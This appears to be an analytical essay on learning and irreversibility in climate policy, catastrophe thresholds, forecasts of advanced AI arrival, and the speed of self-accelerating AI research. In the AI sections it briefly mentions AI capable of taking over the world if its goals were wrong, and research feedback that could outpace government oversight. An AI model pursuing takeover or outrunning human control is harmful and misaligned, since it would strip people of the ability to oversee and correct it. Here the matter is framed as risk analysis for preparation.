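Simulations with more realistic numbers mostly agreed with the theory. In the working-paper version of their article, Ulph and Ulph adapted an existing empirical model of global warming. They found that, for most parameter values, a planner who expects better information about damages should cut emissions less today. Narain and Fisher report that in the multi-period simulations, emissions were higher with learning even when the stock of gas was irreversible.

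According to Gollier and colleagues, other modellers, including William Nordhaus, Alan Manne and Richard Richels, found that learning had "little or no effect" on the best policy, and people used these results to support modest emissions cuts. Gollier and colleagues suggested that the models' assumptions partly produced this result. Many of the models had no irreversibility constraint and assumed logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the case in which news has no effect in the model of the toxic product.

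*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) contains a stylised climate model that makes the suggestion easy to check. Output is energy use raised to a power, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the stock of carbon grows. Satisfaction is the logarithm of output, which equals a log E − κQ, where E is energy use, Q is the carbon stock, a is the importance of energy and κ is the strength of climate damage. A tonne emitted today therefore lowers satisfaction by κ for as long as it stays in the air, whatever anyone emits later. If κ is unknown, the planner needs only its average, and the prospect of news cannot change today's average, so the effect of learning is exactly zero. Irreversibility has no effect either, because the logarithm makes the first bit of energy so valuable that people never stop using it.

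So a small number from such a model is weak evidence that learning is unimportant for actual climate policy. Gollier and colleagues called this only a potential explanation, which someone would have to test in a model closer to the one Nordhaus used.

Ambiguity, or not knowing which probabilities are right, does not seem to change the best climate policy much. *Pricing an Unknown Climate* (Jensen and Traeger, 2022) models a planner who dislikes ambiguity and learns how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. This dislike hardly altered the best carbon tax. It had more effect when atmospheric carbon was far above the optimal level, but even then it was not the main influence.

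Narain and Fisher reversed Kolstad's ranking, finding that the permanence of gas had a stronger effect than sunk capital. They changed two assumptions. They treated the stock of gas as irreversible only if neither natural decay nor abatement could reduce it, and they let the chance of a catastrophe rise with the stock, so that abatement reduced that risk. Both changes are reasonable, and the second adds a risk that the smooth damage curves of the earlier models leave out. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, concluded that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for emitting more or less today.

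### The record on climate sensitivity

All these models assume a rate of learning, which can be compared with decades of estimates of climate sensitivity. This is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated it at about 3°C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. Its latest full assessment, from 2021, gives a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, where "likely" means a probability of at least two in three.

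In 42 years the central estimate did not change and the range halved. The variance fell by about three quarters if the two ranges express the same degree of confidence, which is uncertain because Charney's panel attached no probability to its range. That is substantial learning, but nearly all of it came after 2013, so a government that decided in 1979 to wait ten or even thirty years for a narrower range would have gained very little. Over the same 42 years, the concentration of carbon dioxide rose from about 337 to about 416 parts per million.

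Climate sensitivity is only one of the unknowns. Gollier and colleagues noted in 2000 that estimates of economic damage a century ahead differed by a factor of 20. Better physics does not establish how much a given amount of warming will cost.

Slow learning weakens the case for waiting that Ulph and Ulph found. In the example with θ at 0 or 2, a planner who expects news emits 5 in the first period. If no news comes, the planner can cut emissions to 2.5 in the second period, but still ends up with about 6 per cent less net benefit than a planner who expected no news. A planner who emits 3.33 because they expect no news loses about 4 per cent if it does arrive. Neither error is disastrous here, because damage rises smoothly and later cuts can make up for much of the excess.

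### A catastrophe that may already be under way

Later cuts are a poor remedy if emissions have already triggered an unstoppable change. The Greenland ice sheet may begin to melt irreversibly at some temperature, but scientists do not know which, and decades could pass between crossing that point and seeing the result. Liski and Salanié model a planner who controls a stock, such as cumulative emissions. Crossing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that strikes only after a random delay, and the planner cannot observe the trigger until the catastrophe occurs. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice, who can turn back after the first crack and will be hurt less if the ice gives way closer to shore.

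They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that past levels of the stock have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet struck. Suppose the stock rose quickly to a level that had a 20 per cent chance of lying above the threshold, and that the delay averages 30 years. Just after the rise, the legacy is 20 per cent. If the stock rises no further and the catastrophe does not strike, the legacy falls to about 8 per cent after 30 years and 3 per cent after 60. A recent rise therefore leaves a larger legacy than an old one, so two countries with the same stock today can face different risks.

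The planner's response to a large legacy depends on two target levels. Let g be the gain from holding a slightly larger stock, ignoring catastrophe. Let D be the loss if a catastrophe occurs, D′ the amount by which one more unit of stock increases that loss, and h the chance that one more unit crosses the threshold if the stock has not crossed it yet. Let β, which is less than 1, be the factor that discounts losses for the delay.

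Q<sub>D</sub> is the level to aim for if the catastrophe is certain to happen. Adding to the stock can no longer trigger it but can increase the damage, so the planner stops where g = βD′. Q<sub>E</sub> is the level at which to stop if past levels have certainly not triggered a catastrophe. In that case, each further unit risks the whole of D, so the planner stops where g = βhD.

If Q<sub>E</sub> is below Q<sub>D</sub>, a larger legacy makes the planner less cautious. This happens when the loss is much the same whatever the stock, so that restraint does little to soften it. The planner raises the stock and, if the best stopping point is finite, stops where

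g = β[(1 − π)hD + πD′],

with π standing for the legacy at that moment. As π grows, the weight moves from the large term hD to the small term D′, and the stopping point rises. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If the catastrophe is probably coming anyway, people may as well enjoy the benefits while they last.

If Q<sub>D</sub> is below Q<sub>E</sub>, a larger legacy makes the planner more cautious. Restraint now limits the damage from a catastrophe that may be coming, so a planner who faces a large enough legacy reduces the stock at once. As years pass without a catastrophe, the legacy shrinks and the planner lets the stock grow again. The legacy affects the path of the stock but not its long-run level.

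Liski and Salanié apply this to an uncertain carbon budget, the total that people can emit without triggering catastrophe. Suppose a unit of emissions is worth 1, the delay averages 30 years and the discount rate is 2 per cent, so β is 0.625. If each unit in the air adds 1 to the eventual loss, the discounted loss is 0.625, which is less than the unit is worth. Even a planner who knew that catastrophe was coming would therefore keep emitting, and with a large enough legacy the planner emits without limit and is certain to trigger it. If each unit adds 4, the discounted loss is 2.5. A planner whose stock is already above Q<sub>E</sub> then holds it steady if the legacy is below 40 per cent, and cuts it for a time if the legacy is higher.

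The cautious response is possible only if people can reduce the stock. For carbon dioxide, this means removing it from the air faster than people emit it, on a scale that nobody has achieved. If people cannot do this, a planner who inherits a large stock can only stop adding to it.

Liski and Salanié also use the legacy to interpret the Covid-19 pandemic, with the number of infected people as the stock and health-system collapse as the catastrophe. In one simulation, the planner would stop at 50 infections if past levels were certainly harmless and at 110 if collapse were certain. They suggest that Sweden was lenient because its state epidemiologist thought the virus could not be contained, while Finland and Norway locked down early because they thought they could still prevent the worst. This explanation holds only if restraint would have done little to soften a collapse. If it would have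 saved many lives, Sweden's pessimism was a reason for a stricter lockdown. Similarly, believing that it is too late to prevent dangerous climate change could support either giving up or cutting emissions faster, depending on how much worse each further tonne would make the outcome.

### Binding later decision-makers

A planner who cannot observe the tipping point also has trouble keeping to a plan. Louise Guillouet and David Martimort study a planner whose activity adds to a stock and who faces a higher risk of catastrophe once the stock passes an unknown tipping point. The planner initially wants to commit to low activity in the future, but becomes more tempted to raise activity above the plan as the stock grows. A precautionary rule, which they define as a cap that nobody can adjust for a fixed time, might prevent this. Their example is Switzerland's 2017 decision to ban genetically modified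 crops for four years.

Guillouet and Martimort have changed their verdict on the cap more than once. In *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (2019), they concluded that the cap is never optimal because it stops people from acting on useful information. In a paper with the same title (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020), they found that the cap is optimal if the stock is unlikely to pass the tipping point early on, when later decision-makers would otherwise raise activity too fast. Their *Acting in the Darkness* finds that decision-makers who cannot see their predecessors' actions make mistakes that do little harm.

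The latest version, Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, makes a stronger case for the cap by assuming a bias in later officials, who see the current stock but ignore what the years without catastrophe have revealed. Suppose there was initially an even chance that the tipping point lay at zero, so that any activity was already dangerous, and that in that case catastrophe would strike at a rate of 5 per cent a year. After 20 years without catastrophe, the probability that the danger is already present should fall to 27 per cent, but a new official who ignores those years still puts it at 50 per cent.

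Officials who are too pessimistic in this way allow too much activity. Catastrophe ends all benefits in this model, whatever the size of the stock, so someone who believes that the tipping point has passed sees little reason to hold back. Liski and Salanié describe the same fatalism, but here it rests on a mistake. An early cap on activity corrects the excess and slows the growth of the stock, which gives more time for the absence of disaster to count as evidence. Guillouet and Martimort prove that the cap helps when the more distant of the two possible tipping points is either very near or very far, but not for every distance in between. If officials are instead too optimistic, the best rule may be a minimum level of activity. The case for a cap therefore depends more on institutions than on uncertainty, and an agency with a long memory would have less need of one.

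### Other risks that accumulate

Pesticide in soil, nitrate in groundwater and resistant bacteria in hospitals also build up over time. For a planner who cares only about averages, how the prospect of news about such a risk affects today's choice depends largely on how harm grows with the total. If each unit does more harm than the one before, later restraint can make up for much of the early excess, so the prospect of news favours waiting. If every unit does the same harm, it makes no difference to today's choice. If harm levels off, so that the early units do most of the harm, later restraint achieves little and the prospect of news favours acting now.

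This assumes that researchers can discover the danger before the harm occurs. Where they cannot, the only evidence of safety is that no harm has appeared yet, and the strength of that evidence depends on how fast the stock has grown. If harm takes 30 years on average to appear, ten years without it lower a legacy risk of 20 per cent only to 15 per cent, even if nobody adds to the stock. And if the stock doubles every five years, three quarters of it was added in the last ten. Most of the levels reached so far are then too recent for the absence of harm to be reassuring.

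## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

In models of climate policy, the main unknown is how much damage emissions will do. With advanced AI, forecasters also disagree about when it will arrive. The date matters because a safeguard finished a year late may be worth nothing, while one finished ten years early protects no better than one finished just in time. The case for prevention therefore depends on how likely advanced AI is to arrive in particular years and how far forecasts will move before governments have to decide. Forecasters have moved their dates by decades since 2018 and by years during 2026 alone.

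### Milestones and dates

The AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives forecast dates for the second and third of these milestones, assuming nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

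Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts "Minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the kinds of cognitive task people typically can. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord sets a higher threshold, which he calls transformative AI. It would be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, is about the automation of AI research and development.

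| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50 per cent before 2028, provisionally 65 |
| METR, February 2026 | 99 per cent of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
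| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years ahead |

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2038 arises because the forecasts are for different milestones. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that an extraordinarily intelligent system could still lack the experience that senior jobs require, and that acquiring it might take anywhere from six months to 20 years. Someone could therefore accept both an early date for the Superhuman AI Researcher and a much later one for transformative AI.

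Most of these forecasts also span a wide range of dates, which a median does not show. Early in 2026 *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of early dates, thought 2028 was the most likely year for TED-AI to arrive, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

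Older forecasts put advanced AI much further away. Over five years, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forecasting website Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5. In a 2022 survey, researchers who publish at the main AI conferences gave a median date of 2060 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year later, the median was 2047. Individual researchers disagreed greatly in both surveys.

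### METR's time horizons

The evidence forecasters cite most often is METR's measure of time horizons. METR gives AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025.

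To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon the milestone requires. In April 2026 Kokotajlo thought that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of about a year of work, or roughly 2,000 hours. That is a little over six doublings from 27 hours, which takes 22 months at the current rate and ends in the autumn of 2028. Lifland's estimate in the original version of the AI Futures Project model was 125 years of work. That is 13 doublings away, which at the same rate means the autumn of 2030. (Both requirements refer to tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, which is a harder standard than METR's headline figure, so the true dates on this method would be somewhat later.)

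The doubling time may also change. If each doubling is easier than the one before, the horizon grows faster than exponentially and the milestone comes sooner. METR found that changing the one parameter that governs this in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Errors in the measurements matter less than these two assumptions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the date at which models reach any given horizon by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder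 tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

A more serious difficulty is that multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, whereas beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. This does not undermine the trend among longer tasks, which is the range current models have reached, but the human times for those tasks are less reliable. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

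The tasks also do not cover everything that AI research requires. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks that a computer can mark, but it is harder to train one this way to choose a research direction. If that kind of judgment improves more slowly, forecasts based on the software trend will be too early for every milestone beyond the Automated Coder.

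### Revisions since 2018

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their medians for years, so their forecasts are unusually easy to check. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects the figures up to January 2026. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* in April 2026.

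| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts both moved later during 2025. Lifland changed his partly because the group corrected its own model, so not every revision reflects news about AI. In April 2026 both forecasts moved earlier again, because METR's newest measurements showed faster growth and coding agents had become much more useful. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

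The group also compares events with its 2025 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent and moved the dates only slightly.

The November revision was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher sooner than anyone else in the group, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from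 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7.

They then projected the speed-up forward in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The revision is therefore sensitive to a few recent estimates. Outsiders cannot check the most important one, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

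### Changed definitions

A forecaster can change a date by changing the forecast's assumptions, without changing any belief about AI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would now assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. It had been unclear whether its earlier forecasts allowed for government intervention, and some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none.

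Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody intervenes, and a one-in-five chance that governments would delay it past that date. The unconditional probability is then 40 per cent. A forecaster who publishes 40 per cent in the spring and 50 per cent in the summer may only have switched from the unconditional probability to the conditional one, without becoming more confident of an early arrival.

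The figures in the longer record are not directly comparable either. In November 2020 Kokotajlo forecast the date of a "point of no return", and in November 2023 he forecast the date when AI could do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. At the start of 2026, several newspapers compared the most likely year in his old forecast with the median in his new one, and reported that he had postponed AI's arrival by years. His median at the time of *AI 2027* was already 2028. METR's measurements are also hard to compare, since its November figure comes from a different set of tasks than the one-hour figure of March 2025.

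### A test for predictable drift

A rational forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who gives an event a 40 per cent chance today and expects to give it 50 per cent next month should give it 50 per cent now. The listener's beliefs in the umbrella example have this property.

The same property limits how much a forecaster's probabilities should move. Let p be today's probability of an event and q the probability after some news. Because q averages p, the average of (q − p)² equals the average of q² minus p², which can be rearranged as

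E[(q − p)²] = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)].

The left side is the expected squared movement, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty, measured by the variance p(1 − p). In the umbrella example both sides are 0.09. Over a series of revisions, the expected sum of the squared movements also equals the expected fall in uncertainty from beginning to end. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this equality into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021).

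The test can detect both overreaction and underreaction to news. A forecaster who moves from 50 per cent to 70 and back to 50, then does the same again, has accumulated 0.16 of squared movement but is as uncertain as at the start. If many of the forecaster's series look like this, the forecaster is overreacting. Another forecaster moves from 50 per cent to 100 in ten steps of 5 points. The uncertainty has fallen by 0.25 but the squared movements add up to only 0.025, which suggests that this forecaster was underreacting. A single series can't prove either fault, because the equality holds only on average.

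The test requires repeated probabilities for the same event, but AI forecasters mostly publish medians, and the few series of probabilities that exist are too short to be useful. Lifland put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at a little over 10 per cent in 2021 and about 20 per cent in July 2022. The squared movement was about 0.01, and the uncertainty rose from about 0.09 to 0.16. This can happen to a rational forecaster, because an event becomes harder to predict as its probability rises towards 50 per cent. The AI Futures Project similarly told a reader that its uncertainty about dates should fall on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily rise if AI turns out to be further away.

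The November revision is another case. The most aggressive of the group's August forecasts gave a probability of less than 4 per cent that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. If METR's central estimate is right, that probability should now be close to 1, and the squared movement is about 24 times the forecaster's initial uncertainty. A good forecaster will be this surprised about one time in 25. Lifland and colleagues also chose the 1.7 figure after seeing METR's estimate, which makes the surprise look larger than it would have if they had fixed the threshold in advance. The miss is still a reason to trust the model less, and the group has begun to look for what went wrong.

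Medians allow a rougher check. Kokotajlo's has changed 11 times since 2018 and reversed direction only twice. If every change were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer reversals would occur about one time in 18. This may indicate under-reaction, but medians can drift even when a forecaster updates correctly. Suppose AI has a 16 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. The median is always four years away, so it slips by a year whenever a year passes without AI. This happens about five times in six; otherwise, AI arrives well before the median. The mean date does not drift on average. Drift in the median could explain part of the movement towards later dates in 2025, but not the long run of earlier dates before it.

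Scoring many forecasters at once gives stronger evidence of predictable error. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. These forecasters all faced the same 18 months, so their errors amount to far fewer independent cases than there were forecasters, which weakens the case for moving every date earlier.

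Forecasters can also overcorrect for a recent surprise. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. A month later, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than twice the previous record, and Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In November, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original median, although it was measured on different tasks.

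A proper test would need a group of forecasters to give probabilities every month or quarter for the same list of events, such as TED-AI before 2028, before 2030 and before 2035, without changing the definitions or the assumptions about government policy. Many of the events would have to resolve within a few years. Metaculus keeps histories of this kind for individual questions, so researchers could do much of the work with its archive.

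### How an uncertain date affects preparation

Suppose some preparation for advanced AI, such as training inspectors or negotiating a treaty, takes L years and is useful only if it is complete when AI arrives. A government can start now or in a year. Either start is too late if AI arrives in less than L years, and either is in time if it arrives after L + 1 years. Starting now makes a difference only if AI arrives between L and L + 1 years from now, so the benefit of starting now is the harm the preparation would prevent multiplied by the probability that AI arrives in that year.

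Two forecasts can have the same average arrival time for advanced AI, such as 10 years, but different ranges. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from year 8 to year 12, each year in that range has a probability of 1/4. If the range is instead year 2 to year 18, each year has a probability of 1/16.

| Chance that a year's delay makes the preparation too late | Arrival in years 8 to 12 | Arrival in years 2 to 18 |
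|---|---|---|
| Preparation takes 5 years | 0 | 1/16 |
| Preparation takes 10 years | 1/4 | 1/16 |

The wider forecast makes the five-year preparation more urgent and the ten-year preparation less urgent. The current spread of a forecast therefore cannot show by itself whether to start now. If either preparation would prevent harm worth 100, and starting a year early costs 10 in interest and lost alternatives, a government with the narrow forecast should start the ten-year preparation now and the five-year one later. With the wide forecast, each year's delay adds 6.25 in expected harm, which is less than 10, so the government should delay both.

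Urgency is also different from the chance that a preparation is useful at all. The wide forecast makes the five-year preparation more urgent but less likely to be ready in time. If the preparation starts now, it is certain to be ready before AI arrives under the narrow forecast, but has a 3/16 chance of being too late under the wide one. For the ten-year preparation, the chance of being too late is one half under both forecasts.

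Real forecasts are lopsided, with a peak in the next few years and a long tail. Ord breaks Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for TED-AI down by US presidential term: 28 per cent in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. If the probability is spread evenly within each term, a five-year preparation begun in early 2026 would finish in 2031, when the chance of TED-AI arriving is about 9 per cent a year. A ten-year preparation would finish in 2036, when the chance is only about 3 per cent a year. Delay would therefore have increased the chance of finishing too late by nearly three times as much for the five-year preparation. The ten-year preparation had about a 74 per cent chance of finishing too late even if it began at once.

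Since then, the forecast arrival date has moved earlier. If TED-AI has a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, an inspectorate that takes three years to build has at least that chance of being too late. A measure that postponed AI's arrival by a year would help every unfinished preparation as much as having started it a year earlier.

### Waiting for news about the date

So far, the government learns nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that a year from now forecasters will know exactly when AI will arrive. A government that waits can then avoid paying for preparations that would be ready too late. Let the preparations cost K and prevent harm worth V if they are ready in time, and ignore interest.

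With the wide forecast and a five-year preparation, starting now gains V if AI arrives between years 5 and 6, which has a probability of 1/16. It wastes K if AI arrives before year 6 and the government would have declined to start once it had the news, which has a probability of 4/16. Starting now is therefore better only if V is more than 4K, or more than 9K for the ten-year preparation. If no news were coming, any positive chance that the year mattered would be enough reason to start.

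Spending on prevention is the irreversible step here, so expected learning favours delay, as it did for Kolstad's planner who could not recover money spent on abatement. The effect shrinks if the government can stop partway. Suppose it pays in equal yearly instalments and can cancel after the first. It then risks only a fifth of the cost of the five-year preparation, and should start now if V is more than 1.6K. For the ten-year preparation, the threshold falls from 9K to 1.8K. Preparations that a government can begin cheaply and abandon later are therefore worth starting even when it expects to learn a great deal.

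Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to disappear until the events are about to happen, when only the bluntest responses will remain. The November revision fits this view fairly well. The forecasters changed their beliefs a lot within three months, but by their own estimate this came only a year or so before the Superhuman AI Researcher. News that comes so late is useful for choosing measures that take months, such as a pause, but almost useless for choosing those that take five years.

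### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord concludes that people should plan for the whole range of dates. Some should hedge against an early arrival, for which society is least prepared, and he thinks governments do too little of this. But he thinks people already working on AI risk are neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have without a deadline.

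That figure shows that the book may be worth writing, but it doesn't show how soon the author should start. On Ord's forecast, about 30 per cent of the probability falls between five years from now and 2038, or roughly 4 per cent a year. Delaying the book by a year would therefore reduce its value by about 4 per cent, because the author might miss the deadline. The 80 per cent also depends heavily on the forecast. For someone who gives AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within five years, the book keeps only half its value.

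Ord expects the world to be very different if advanced AI arrives late. By 2035 there may be different leading companies, a different US government and much stronger public feeling about AI. He concludes that people should be less attached to plans that depend on present conditions, and less willing to compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge now.

Others reply that most people should still concentrate on early arrival. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, so each person's effort counts for more. Measures are also easier to design for a world that resembles the present one. Early arrival is more dangerous because it leaves less time to make AI safe. Work done for an early date often remains useful if AI arrives late. Ord conceded several of these advantages to Wiblin, including that such work is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejects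 the advice that everyone should work only on projects that produce results within a year or two.

The best share of effort to devote to early arrival depends on its probability, p, and on how many times more good a given effort does if AI arrives early, m. If returns diminish as logarithmic utility implies, that share is pm/(pm + 1 − p).

| Share of effort for early arrival | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
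|---|---|---|---|
| p = 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 33 per cent | 50 per cent |
| p = 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 80 per cent |

With Ord's one-in-five probability of early arrival, early arrival deserves more than half the effort only if work on it is more than four times as effective as work on late arrival. With a probability of one half, any advantage in effectiveness is enough. Both sides could therefore disagree only about the forecast and still recommend dividing the effort differently. Even in the most lopsided case in the table, a fifth of the effort should go to late arrival, because the first few people to work on a neglected possibility do the most good. Ord suggests that individuals specialise, with some working as if AI will arrive soon and others as if it will arrive late, so that each can commit fully to one kind of project while the community covers both.

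## How fast AI could advance once it speeds up its own research

The theorem of Gollier and colleagues assumes that new information arrives while people can still act on it. For advanced AI, whether this holds depends on both when it arrives and how fast it then improves (its "takeoff speed"). If AI systems help build better systems, which then do more of the research, AI could advance too fast for any government to respond in time.

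### Returns to research

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. Companies can copy an AI system and run the copies at the same time, so automating this work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Progress might not speed up much even then, because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones.

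In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether the returns to software research are above or below one. These returns, ρ, are the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, computing power is fixed, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the effective number of AI researchers. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/ρ) times as much effort as the last, but twice as many researchers supply it, so it takes 2^(1/ρ)/2 times as long.

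With ρ = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. With ρ = 1, they all take equally long, and with ρ = ½, each takes twice as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 20 months with ρ = 2, five years with ρ = 1 and more than 500 years with ρ = ½. Small errors in estimating ρ therefore lead to very different forecasts.

### Computing power and the remaining human work

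Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need computing power. If labour and computing power contribute equally and can partly replace each other (the Cobb-Douglas assumption), ten times the labour with computing power fixed multiplies research output by the square root of ten, about 3.2. If they replace each other poorly, so that output follows their harmonic mean, the same increase in labour multiplies output by only about 1.8, and no amount of labour can more than double it.

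In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labour could replace computing power in AI research. In their baseline model, it could do so easily. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, it could hardly do so at all. The data were too sparse to decide between the two models. Eth and Davidson also consider training time as a limit on progress, since researchers cannot learn from a new system until they have finished training it.

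Work that AI cannot do also limits how fast research can go. If AI did 26 per cent of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. It would go 10 times as fast if AI did 90 per cent, and 100 times as fast at 99 per cent. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, so a steady rise in the automated share could precede a sudden rise in speed.

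### Estimates of takeoff speed

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates these effects together. It estimates how long each doubling of AI's boost to research would take compared with the last if AI improved only at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer. Doublings get faster in 38 per cent of simulations, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as much as the group assumed when writing *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The simulations also include growing computing power, which makes takeoff faster than these ratios alone imply.

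Lifland used the model to forecast the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model gave a 26 per cent chance that the transition would take less than a year and a 43 per cent chance of less than three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, partly because AI might also speed up chip design and production.

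Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made a separate estimate for Forethought in 2025, starting from the point when AI research is fully automated. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that the feedback would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Their estimate and AI Futures Project's both depend heavily on judgement. AI Futures Project describes many of its model's inputs as intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its arrival dates.

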